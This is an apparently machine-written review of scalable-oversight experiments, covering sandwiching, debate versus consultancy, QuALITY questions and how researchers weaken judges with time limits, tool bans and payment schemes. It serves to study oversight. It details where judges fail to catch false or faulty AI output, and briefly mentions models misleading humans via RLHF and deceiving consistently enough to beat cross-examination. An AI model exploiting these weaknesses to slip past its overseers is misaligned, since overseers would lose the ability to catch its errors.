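# Limiting Judges' Time, Tools and Search to Simulate Weaker Oversight of AI

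## Why experimenters weaken the judge on purpose

Scalable oversight is the task of supervising AI systems reliably, even when they are more capable than their supervisors. In practice, a supervisor mostly checks one output at a time, deciding whether an answer is right, a program works, or a summary matches its source. The person or model making these decisions is called the judge. The decisions matter because developers use them to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs like those that earned high ratings. If the judges cannot tell a true answer from one that only sounds true, training will reward both.

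Human judges already have trouble keeping up with AI outputs. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that as these outputs grow longer and more complex, the human is "fast becoming the weak link", and that errors people make under time pressure end up in the trained system. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes millions of lines of code too complicated for anyone to follow. Researchers have proposed several ways to help the judge, most of which use AI systems to question or criticise other AI systems, but it is hard to find out whether any of them works.

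Suppose a model predicts how a new chemical will behave in soil over fifty years, using reasoning that no chemist can follow, and an oversight method approves the prediction. Nobody can tell whether the method was right to approve it. On the forum LessWrong, juan v argues that researchers cannot study scalable oversight directly on the tasks they care about, because they would not know whether the system had achieved its goals. There is also little operating experience to learn from. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has documented a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

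Experimenters take questions whose answers they already know and make the judge worse at answering them. For instance, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes with a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. An imposed limit is a restriction of this kind on the judge's time, tools, search or visible text. It makes the judge less capable than the model, while the experimenters can still check whether the judge is right.

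### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The model is more capable at the task than the participants but less capable than experts, who check the outcome. Bowman and colleagues worked out the details. The participants understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of what they lack but does not reliably use it when someone simply asks. The experts could do the whole task themselves, so they stay out of it until the end.

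Cotra's example was medical advice. A large language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated research and uninformed social media posts. The experiment tests whether a group of people with no medical training can get the model to give only sound advice. They may prompt it, cross-examine it or retrain it, but they may not ask a doctor or open a medical textbook. Textbooks are banned because the experiment is meant to imitate overseeing a model that is better than every doctor, and no textbook would settle whether that model's advice was good.

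The participants adjust their method until they are convinced that the model is doing the task properly, and the doctors mark the results only after that. If the participants were wrong, the researchers revise the method and start again. They want a method that non-experts could get right on the first attempt, because no expert could mark the results of a system that surpassed all human experts.

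Few experiments follow the full design. Bowman and colleagues themselves dropped the live experts and scored participants against a multiple-choice test with known answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also replaced the human participants with weaker language models. Both shortcuts make experiments much cheaper, but theylimit the research to questions that somebody has already settled, when oversight will be hardest on questions that nobody has.

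### Debate and consultancy

Debate is the oversight method that researchers have tested most through sandwiching. Two debaters defend opposing answers, and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need a list of everything relevant to the two places, because each debater has a reason to find the weakest point in the other's case. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper presents as something to test in each setting.

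"AI safety via debate" used a weakened judge in its first test. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise handwritten digits from only a few pixels of each image, which the debaters picked. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one adviser is assigned the right or the wrong answer and tries to persuade the judge, who can ask questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave the adviser a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer. They designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with a single source that knows more than the judge and may be arguing for something false.

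*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) explains that experimenters assign an adviser wrong answers to defend so that a judge can't score well just by believing it. Current models are mostly truthful, so if the model chose its own answer, a judge who believed whatever it said would score very well. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to pick its side on a sample of school mathematics problems, it argued for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who trusted it blindly would therefore have been right more than 90% of the time, with no oversight taking place.

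It also makes consultancy easy to beat. As Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out, a win for debate over consultancy shows only that judges do better when they always hear both sides than when, half the time, they hear only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues concede that the baseline is weak for this reason. Comparing debate with the same judge working alone is the more demanding test.

### QuALITY

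Many of these experiments use questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, and the rest are magazine articles and other non-fiction. They average 5,159 tokens (the words and word fragments that software splits text into). Each question has four options, so blind guessing would get 25% right on average.

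The QuALITY questions suit weakened judges because shortcuts mostly fail on them. The question writers had read the whole text and earned bonuses for questions that stumped people who had only 45 seconds to look for the answer. About half the questions stumped most of these people, and those questions form a subset called QuALITY-HARD. Picking the option that shares the most words with the text is correct 26.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. General knowledge helps little because most of the texts are obscure fiction.

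The literature repeatedly uses 93.5% accuracy as the ceiling for unhurried human readers. That figure comes from the majority vote of three people on 367 questions from 20 texts, so it describes a small panel rather than a typical reader. On the hard subset, the same panels reached 89.1%. An experiment that compares one judge's score on hard questions with 93.5% therefore uses a ceiling that is too high, because the figure comes from a panel and includes easier questions.

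### What each limit takes from the judge

Under a time limit, judges keep their knowledge, their judgement and access to the whole text, but don't have time to read and check all of it. A hurried judge may not be a fair stand-in for one outclassed by the AI, and this concern applies to all work that uses time limits.

Without tools or search, a judge can't look up facts or calculate reliably. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a simple calculator to the models that argued about school mathematics problems but not to the model that judged them. For a human judge, the equivalent might be a ban on web search, which would force the judge to rely on memory.

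Hiding the text restricts a judge more than a time limit does, because the judge can't compensate by reading faster or searching more cleverly. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues, the judges never saw the story that the debate was about. They had to rely entirely on the debaters' arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal.

When the judge is a language model, experimenters can also restrict its reasoning. Language models often do better on hard questions if they first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Kenton and colleagues let their debaters and consultants reason privately in this way before addressing the judge. If experimenters prevent the judge from doing the same, or cap the length of its reasoning, it is less able to work through a problem but keeps everything it learned in training.

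All of these limits handicap a judge who could otherwise do the task. Experimenters can instead choose a judge who could not do it even without them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people with no expertise in ten little-known scientific and technological topics and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. The participants were weak judges because they did not know the subject, not because a text was hidden or their time was limited. Their accuracy on two-way choices rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) takes a similar approach to software design. Users who cannot fully specify or verify what they want steer a stronger model, and experts assess the result.

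Kenton and colleagues give the main argument for this alternative. A judge who sees only quotations is, in their word, "artificially" limited, because the judge lacks only access to the full passage. Future AI systems will probably surpass people in many ways at once, including reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, so the gap in an experiment should also come from several abilities. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) adds a more specific doubt about experiments with hidden passages. Debate often beats consultancy in these experiments, but the advantage shrinks once the judge can see the passage. That suggests that part of the gain came from the debaters supplying evidence rather than from the judge getting better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

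Imposed limits are still useful despite these objections because experimenters can control them. They can give a judge two minutes or twenty, then have the same person answer similar questions without a time limit to measure how much the limit hurt performance. They can't adjust a person's expertise so precisely or temporarily. When experimenters instead choose judges who are already less capable than their advisers, the gap is also hard to quantify. Carro and colleagues used benchmark rankings to establish that their debater was more capable than their model judges, and acknowledge that this measure is limited.

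### Measuring the gap

Three accuracies describe an experiment of this kind. Unassisted accuracy is how often the limited judge is right without help from a model; it is the floor. The expert reference is the accuracy of experts or unhurried readers on the same task, and it serves as the ceiling. Assisted accuracy, the result under test, normally falls somewhere between them, and the share of the gap closed says where:

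Share of the gap closed = (assisted accuracy − unassisted accuracy) ÷ (expert reference − unassisted accuracy)

In an invented example, judges have ten minutes to decide whether a summary of a court ruling is accurate. They are right 58% of the time alone and 79% of the time with an AI assistant, while lawyers with no time limit are right 94% of the time. The assistant adds 21 points, which closes 58% of the 36-point gap between the unaided judges and the lawyers. A share of zero would mean that the assistant didn't help, and a negative share would mean that it made the judges less accurate.

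A similar fraction appears in research on training. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to simulate people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives their measure, the performance gap recovered, in the same form as the formula above. The floor is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels.

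A method that recovers most of the performance gap between two models in one setting may not work as well in others. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of AI agents had recovered 0.97 of the gap between two small models, compared with 0.23 for human researchers. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a full-sized production model.

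### Two conditions for a useful limit

An imposed limit has to lower the judge's unassisted accuracy well below the expert reference while leaving the judge able to use help. Bowman and colleagues designed their first experiment to show that existing tasks could meet both requirements.

The share of the gap closed is harder to measure when the gap is small. With 200 questions, chance can easily shift measured accuracy by three points. In the invented case above, where the gap is 36 points, that error changes the share closed by about 8 percentage points. If the judges had scored 88% alone, the gap would be 6 points and the same error would change the share by 50 percentage points. Even a weaker judge may not leave enough room for improvement. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 judged claims on which it had been given no particular prior belief, and it was right 84.9% of the time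 before reading any debate. Debate could add at most about 15 points, and it added 5.5.

The second condition, that the judge can check the help it gets, is easier to overlook because when a judge fails it, the oversight method can seem to be at fault. Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic problems were correct, with a critic arguing for or against each solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In the other two it made no difference, and the judges checked the solutions far less often after hearing from the critic. They summarised its objections instead of testing them. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the weak critics or the judges' lack of checking was to blame. Still, a debate is of little use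 to a judge who needs help but cannot check it.

A shorter time limit lowers a judge's unassisted accuracy, but it also leaves less time to read the adviser's answers and think of the next question. A judge given thirty seconds with a QuALITY story will be much less accurate without help, and will have no time to read a debate about the story.

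## Choosing the time limit

Experiments published since 2025 have given judges between 15 seconds and 20 minutes per item. Some researchers estimate how long the whole task takes and allow a small fraction of that time, while others shorten the limit until unassisted judges fail. A researcher can also time a pilot group first, then allow judges enough time to read whatever help the experiment provides.

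### Starting from the full reading time

Bowman and colleagues set a five-minute limit, well below the 15 to 30 minutes it takes to read a full story of about 5,000 words. They told participants in the instructions that five minutes would usually be too little to read the whole story, and that they would have to ask the AI assistant for help.

Setting a limit this way requires only a guess at how fast people read, but reading speeds vary. One of the five people who answered the QuALITY questions scored 89% without help, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers thought the high scorer was an unusually talented speed-reader. They excluded this judge's results because the five-minute limit had not made the judge weaker than the model.

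Other experiments with QuALITY texts used different limits. Pang and colleagues allowed 45 seconds when they tested how hard their questions were. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) allowed 90 seconds, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) allowed three minutes. A follow-up to the 90-second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave judges five minutes for each of two judgements on the same question.

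| Experiment | Time limit | Share of a 15–30 minute reading | Words read at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 45 seconds | 2.5–5% | 125–250 |
| Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 90 seconds | 5–10% | 250–500 |
| Wen and colleagues | 3 minutes | 10–20% | 500–1,000 |
| Bowman and colleagues | 5 minutes | 17–33% | 830–1,670 |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 5 minutes per judgement | 17–33% | 830–1,670 |

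The last column assumes that a judge reads straight through from the first line, but few people in a hurry would do that. They search for keywords or jump to a quoted passage. The two-turn judges also had a second five minutes, so they could have spent ten minutes with the text by their final answer, a third to two thirds of the time a full reading takes.

A time limit per question is only tight if each question comes with a new text. When Pang and colleagues had people check the questions without a time limit, each person read one story and answered all 20 questions about it, along with 60 short questions about the quality of those questions. This took 50 to 60 minutes, or at most three minutes per question. Bowman and colleagues allowed more than three minutes for a single question, but a judge given a new story has to use that time to find out what it is about.

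Researchers also borrow limits from earlier papers, sometimes loosely. Wen and colleagues cite two debate studies by Parrish and colleagues as a precedent for a three-minute limit, although those studies used 90 seconds and five minutes.

### Short enough for unassisted judges to fail

Pang and colleagues used their time limit to find out which questions someone could answer by skimming the story or searching it for a word. They called this test speed validation. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, first read a question and its four options for as long as they liked, with the story hidden. They then pressed a button that revealed the story for 40 seconds. After it disappeared, they had five more seconds to choose an answer.

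Five workers tried each question, and it counted as easy if at least three got it right. The HARD subset contains the questions that most of the workers got wrong but that unhurried readers could answer.

A time limit used to sort questions into hard and easy can be too short or too long. If nobody could find anything in the time allowed, nearly every question would count as hard and the label would be meaningless. Nearly every question would count as easy if workers had half an hour. With a limit of 45 seconds, the workers answered 48.2% of questions correctly, and the questions split almost evenly between hard and easy.

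Low accuracy could also have meant that the workers weren't trying. To check, the researchers included one catch question of their own in every ten. A single keyword search was enough to answer it. For example, it might ask who spoke a quoted line. The workers got 83.8% of these questions right, so most of them were making an effort, and 45 seconds was long enough for an easy search.

With practice, workers' accuracy under the same 45-second limit rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. Other things being equal, a question was therefore more likely to enter the HARD subset early in the project than late. Anyone who chooses a time limit because unassisted judges fail under it should check that those judges still fail at the end of data collection.

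The HARD questions don't seem to require much more of the story than the easy ones. Untimed readers thought that 26.1% of the HARD questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of the easy ones. The readers often disagreed about this, so the real difference could be larger. But the time limit seems to have mainly selected questions whose answers are hard to find quickly. Untimed panels got 97.0% of the easy questions right and did only about eight points worse on the HARD ones.

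When later experiments give hurried judges HARD questions, the judges' unassisted accuracy will be low partly because Pang and colleagues selected questions that hurried people get wrong.

*Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a similar time limit for checking images. Forty volunteers looked at images with short descriptions, some containing exactly one wrong word, and had 15 seconds to find the error. The researchers wanted quick, intuitive judgements to help them tell obvious errors from elusive ones.

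### Timing a pilot group

The two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues set its limit by measuring how long judges needed to read the help.

The study tested whether debate helps people choose between two answers to a QuALITY question. Professional writers wrote the debates. A judge saw an argument for each answer, with quotations from the story, and made a first judgement. The judge then saw a counter-argument to each argument and judged again. The earlier 90-second study had found no benefit from opening arguments alone, and the researchers suspected that debate might need counter-arguments to help.

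They hired 32 pilot judges through Upwork, a freelancing site. These judges made their first two judgements without a time limit and without the story. They then had up to five minutes with the story before a third judgement. The researchers kept the 16 who were most accurate at that last stage and looked at how long they had taken:

| Pilot judgement | A quarter finished within | Half finished within | Three quarters finished within |
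|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening arguments | 49 seconds | 73 seconds | 101 seconds |
| After the counter-arguments | 35 seconds | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| With access to the story | 54 seconds | 117 seconds | 195 seconds |

In the main experiment, judges would read arguments and consult the story in the same period. The researchers therefore added the slower times for each activity, 101 and 195 seconds, and rounded the total of 296 seconds up to five minutes per judgement.

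Adding the medians instead would have given a limit of 190 seconds and left many judges short of time. With 296 seconds, about a quarter of judges would run out of time if those who were slow with the arguments were also slow with the story, and fewer would if the two speeds were unrelated.

The estimate may still be too low for some judges. It comes from the more accurate half of the pilot group, and weaker readers may need longer. The pilot judges had also spent about two minutes on the arguments before they saw the story, so their times reflect how long it takes to check an opinion. Forming one from scratch could take longer.

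Debate did not make judges more accurate. Judges who saw the quotations without the arguments chose the right answer 74.8% of the time at both judgements. Accuracy was 72.8% with the arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments, and the differences were not statistically significant. The pilot timings make it less likely that a lack of reading time explains this result. Another possible explanation is that both sides were persuasive. When the researchers rated a sample of the opening arguments out of ten, those for wrong answers averaged 7.2 and those for right answers 7.5. Some questions also asked for interpretation, and a reasonable person could have defended either answer.

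*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) also based its time limit on a pilot. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In the experiment, 66 law students checked whether debt-collection cases met seven legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. The files averaged about 55 pages, and the students had ten minutes per case.

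The research assistants who produced the reference answers took 14.1 minutes per case on average, so the ten-minute limit gave judges about 70% of the time a careful review took. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court that handles these cases average about four minutes, so the experimental judges had more time than the attorneys whose work they were imitating.

The assistant made students 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The reported savings imply that unassisted students spent just under six minutes on the seven requirements, so many probably finished before the limit. Worledge and colleagues expect a shorter limit might increase the assistant's advantage in accuracy, because unassisted reviewers would have to skip checks. But it would also shrink the measured time saving, which would be zero if both groups worked until they ran out of time.

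### What the clock covers

Experiments with the same time limit can give judges different amounts of reading time, depending on when the clock starts and what the limit covers. Pang and colleagues let people read the question before the clock started, as did Parrish and colleagues in both debate studies. Bowman and colleagues started the timer when the participant opened the task, so the five minutes covered reading the question, writing to the model, waiting for its replies, checking them against the story and entering an answer. The conversations averaged 6.3 turns, which leaves less than 50 seconds per turn.

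Participants without the model had the same five minutes but could spend them all on the story, so the time limit put the assisted judges at a small disadvantage. Any improvement they showed came despite this. The limit also means that a model could raise the judges' accuracy by replying faster, without giving better answers.

Judges also need time to submit an answer. In the study by Parrish and colleagues, the story and arguments disappeared after 90 seconds, and the judge then had another 30 seconds to choose. If a single time limit covers both reading and submitting, a cautious judge has to stop reading early.

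Researchers must also decide how to score a judge who does not finish. Pang and colleagues counted a blank as a wrong answer. Bowman and colleagues submitted whatever option the participant had selected when time ran out. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* records a missing response. If people mostly run out of time on the hardest items, leaving those items out makes the judges look better than they are.

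Worledge and colleagues marked every unfinished requirement as satisfied, so a student who ran out of time approved whatever they had not checked. This can only raise the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts. A busy court may do something similar. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had granted every one, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

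Some experiments set one deadline for a whole batch of work. For *GIM* (2026), a set of test questions that combine several kinds of thinking, participants had five hours for 20 questions, including research, conversations with AI models, writing and submission. That is an average of 15 minutes each, but a participant could spend an hour on one question and rush the next. The instructions allowed people to paste in a model's answer, especially when time was short. A judge who runs out of time can therefore defer to the model, and the results may not show this.

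Batch deadlines can also make a stated limit misleading. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find it easier to judge a critique of an answer than the answer itself. They set a limit of 20 minutes per question but enforced it through deadlines for batches of questions, so the limit on each question was not strict. The average time per question exceeded 20 minutes in several conditions and reached 25.4 minutes when people assessed a large model's answers to mathematics problems.

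### Pay and penalties

Paying judges by the task gives them a reason to finish early, whatever the time limit. In speed validation, Pang and colleagues paid $2.25 for ten questions and 20 cents for each correct answer, with no penalty for mistakes. Workers earned $3.28 on average for 11 or 12 minutes of work. Someone clicking at random could have earned about $2.75 in a couple of minutes, so the bonus alone gave workers little reason to read the story. The catch questions gave them a stronger reason, because the researchers removed anyone who got fewer than half of them right in a round.

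The lack of a penalty also encouraged workers to guess once the time was up. They were instructed to make an educated guess if they were unsure, and they could lose access to the task if they left too many blanks. Some of the 48.2% must therefore have been lucky guesses.

In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges could earn money by admitting that they didn't know the answer. They moved a slider towards one answer or left it in the middle to abstain. At first, a fully confident right answer earned 60 cents, a fully confident wrong one lost 60 cents, and an abstention earned 15 cents. The researchers chose these amounts so that judges would do best to abstain unless they were at least 60% sure.

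The judges were more confident than the researchers expected. Several said in a survey that they disliked appearing indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick a side. The researchers then raised the payment for abstaining to 20 cents and cut the reward for a fully confident right answer to 45 cents, with a loss of 55 cents for a wrong one. Abstaining was now the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. The researchers also assured the judges that abstaining often would not disqualify them.

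Under the second payment scheme, abstentions rose from 7–8% of judgements to 20–26%. Wrong answers fell from about 17% to 14% among judges without arguments, and from about 21% to 13% among those with them. Right answers also fell, to 61–67%. On the questions that judges did answer, accuracy under the first scheme was 81% without arguments and 78% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the second scheme, both groups were right 82–83% of the time, so the arguments no longer appeared to reduce accuracy.

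When wrong answers carry little penalty, judges who are short of time guess and make more errors. If the penalty is larger, they abstain more often, and the score then depends on how researchers count abstentions. Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of the payment scheme when they excluded abstentions, but a significant one when they counted them as errors. Wen and colleagues, who gave programmers ten minutes to judge a piece of code, used payments that encouraged guessing, because answering "unsure" earned two dollars, the same as a moderately confident wrong answer.

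A bonus can also change how long judges work when there is no strict time limit. In the fact-checking experiments of *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus slowed people down by about the same amount regardless of how the AI assistance was presented.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that telling half of its 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus had no significant effect on accuracy. But the bonus was hard to earn, because participants had to question an AI model so well that another model, imitating their approach, improved its own accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Nobody managed it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a bonus that pays directly for correct answers.

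### Looser clocks

Several recent oversight studies have avoided tight time limits. Carro and colleagues shortened the debate instead, telling each debater to use at most 100 words per turn to hold the judges' attention. With three turns each, a debate ran to about 600 words, which takes two to four minutes to read at the pace Bowman and colleagues assumed. Parrish and colleagues had similarly capped each argument at 500 characters in their 90-second study so that judges could finish reading it.

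In the fact-checking experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity*, every form of assistance made people take longer. Search results on their own added the most time, possibly because people read them carefully. A time limit that was comfortable for unassisted judges could therefore have been too short for assisted ones. In the court experiment, however, the assistant saved time by pointing to the relevant lines in the files. Researchers therefore need pilot timings for both assisted and unassisted judges.

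A time limit may also serve a purpose other than making judges weaker. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an automated system's corrections of tests, and were told that the aim was to get to know the task, not to do it as well as possible. Their accuracy would therefore be a poor estimate of what careful overseers could achieve.

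Recchia and colleagues set a minimum time, excluding anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question. The median was about seven minutes. Their questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Before talking to the model, participants chose the right one of two answers 55% of the time, slightly better than chance. They were already weak judges of these questions because they lacked specialist knowledge, so a short time limit was unnecessary.

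## Taking away web search, calculators and code execution

An experimenter can take away the judge's tools instead of limiting their time. The judge then has time to read the whole answer and think about it, but this doesn't expose every error.

### What each ban hides

Taking away web search mainly makes it harder for judges to catch false facts that are consistent with the rest of an answer. Suppose an AI model writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934 and therefore turned 50 in 1984. The bridge opened in 1932, and a judge with a search engine would find the mistake in seconds. A judge without one would miss it unless they remembered the date, because the arithmetic is right and nothing else in the sentence looks odd. If the model had written that a bridge opened in 1934 turned 50 in 1994, the judge could have objected without looking anything up.

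Taking away web search also hides invented references, which can look just like real ones until somebody tries to find them. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, mention lawyers in New York and Texas who got into trouble for citing court cases that a language model had made up.

A calculator ban hides less from the judge, and does little to weaken them unless the right and wrong answers are close together. Suppose a model gives £23,487 as the value of £12,400 after 18 years at 3.7% compound interest. The correct figure is £23,847, with two digits swapped. A judge who knows that money doubles in about 19 years at this rate would expect a little under £24,800, so either figure would seem fine. The same estimate would catch an answer of £32,847, and reading the working would show whether the model had used simple interest by mistake. The judge would miss only small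 slips in long calculations.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) gives a code example that is easy to follow by hand. A function takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. A language model wrote an assertion for it, a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. The assertion rebuilds the expected result from the first list but does not account for repeats in that list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion raises an error because its expected result is [1, 1].

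A judge who can run code can try those lists and see the false alarm, while a judge who can only read has to trace the line step by step. Both first have to think of an input that repeats an element in the first list, because neither of the two sample inputs in the function's description does, and the faulty assertion passes on both.

Kaufman and colleagues showed assertions like this to 86 Python programmers. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Judges like these would approve roughly half of the faulty work.

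Running code is also the check that people use most. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), 52.8% of researchers' accounts of how they check AI-written code mentioned running it, and 19.4% mentioned reading it. Many of these researchers only checked that the program ran without an error, which can happen even when its results are wrong. Only 22.5% of accounts mentioned examining the output, and 2.8% mentioned a set of tests. A ban on execution may weaken a judge less than it seems to if the judge would only have checked that the program ran.

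### Judges with a chatbot and judges with the web

Recchia and colleagues ran two studies with nearly opposite rules. In the first, judges could question GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked but were told not to use Google or any other outside service. In the second, judges could research each question on the web for about 20 minutes but could not use ChatGPT or any other generative AI. Most of them also saw an answer that GPT-4 had written in advance, which they could not question. Some of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. A separate group of ten had only the web.

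| What the judge could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First study: conversation with GPT-3.5, no web | 71% |
| Second study: web and GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Second study: web, GPT-4's answer and its research suggestions | 73% |
| Second study: web only | 73% |

Each question had two options, and the model's own answers were right 75% of the time in both studies. A judge who accepted every one of those answers would have matched or exceeded the average accuracy of each of these groups.

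The table does not measure the value of search, because between the two studies the researchers changed the model, recruited more committed people, paid them more and gave them roughly three times as long per question. The web-only group was also very small.

The first study shows how a judge can catch a false answer without search. In 72 conversations, the judge reached the right answer even though GPT-3.5 had got the question wrong when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, the judge had drawn contradictory statements out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. Judges who can't look anything up depend heavily on inconsistency in the model's answers, and Recchia and colleagues warn that this approach would fail against a model that deceived competently or was consistently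 mistaken.

On average, web research led judges to assign a higher probability to the right answer, but when GPT-4 was wrong, it also made them more confident in the wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. Judges who had already seen the model's answer may have taken support for any of its claims as support for its conclusion. An experimenter who allows search may therefore want judges to do their research before they see the model's answer.

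Nahar and colleagues isolated the effect of search by randomly assigning 560 participants to different conditions. Each participant rated nine AI answers to general questions on a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Some answers were true, and others contained a minor or major falsehood. One group saw only the questions and answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third group ran their own searches.

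| Type of answer | No search | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Without search, people rated true answers only 0.32 points above those with a minor falsehood. Search roughly doubled this gap, to 0.62 points with supplied results and 0.74 when people ran their own searches. Even with search, they rated the subtly false answers about 3.4, closer to accurate than inaccurate. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, which means many people had the evidence on their screens but didn't make full use of it.

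Because these are ratings, they don't show how many more answers a judge with search would get right. None of the experiments described here varied access to a calculator or to code execution on its own, so the size of those two effects is a guess.

### When judges may use the whole web

If judges still fail with web access, experimenters don't need to ban it. *Human-AI Complementarity*, from Google DeepMind, suggests that such failures are common. Its human raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models and could research online in every condition. Without AI assistance, they were right 75.1% of the time. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, so a lack of search does not explain the gap.

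Finding the relevant passage was part of the difficulty. On the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, unassisted people scored 69.3%. Giving them a list of the AI's search results did not significantly improve accuracy, but adding quotations the AI had selected raised it to 73.3%. Practice made a bigger difference. In a later round, raters from the same pool, who were now more experienced, scored 82.7% on the full set without assistance.

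Scores varied even more among the ten people in Recchia and colleagues' web-only group. One got 50% right, no better than chance, and another got 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. All ten had the same web access and the same questions on law, surgery and Lojban. They averaged 73%, well short of the specialists who had verified the answers, although the researchers did not test specialists under the same conditions.

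A judge who lacks expertise but has open access to tools is in some ways a better model of future oversight than a judge who is banned from using them. Someone who supervises a more capable AI will presumably have a browser, and will fail because they don't know what to search for or can't tell which source to believe. But experimenters can't easily adjust the gap in expertise between such a judge and the AI.

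News claims may be easier to check. In *Althea* (2026), 321 people judged claims with whatever websites and tools they would normally use, and picked the correct verdict from three options 73.2% of the time. A group that had only read unrelated news scored 59.1%, and two groups that used an AI fact-checking system scored about 84%.

The 14-point difference between the first two groups is not a reliable estimate of what search adds, because the researchers recruited the searchers later instead of assigning people at random. Nobody had asked the news readers to check anything, so some of the difference may come from making an effort. "Whatever tools they would normally use" could also include a chatbot.

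About ten days later, the searchers judged five new claims without tools and scored 77.1%, while the other groups scored between 59% and 61%. Perhaps the searchers had learned to assess claims. If so, a search ban would weaken practised searchers less than one might expect. But only 46% of the searchers came back, compared with 67% to 75% of the other groups, so those who returned may have been better judges from the start.

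People also don't always use the tools they have. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI answers about articles using one of three kinds of supporting material, such as a PDF. The researchers excluded any article for which a participant had not opened enough of the material. Accuracy in the three groups ranged from 80.8% to 85.7%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Excluding non-users is reasonable when comparing tools, but an experiment measuring the effect of a ban should include them, because banning the PDF would not affect judges who would never have opened it.

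### Searching and asking an AI in secret

Most judges in these experiments work at home on their own computers, where nobody can see whether they obey a ban. Bowman and colleagues' sandwiching experiment, for example, prohibited web search. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the ban was an instruction, and the judge had consulted an outside source in one of the 72 conversations they examined. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) excluded 17 of 486 psychology students (3.5%) from an experiment because they reported using external sources. The true numbers are probably higher, since some people won't admit to using them.

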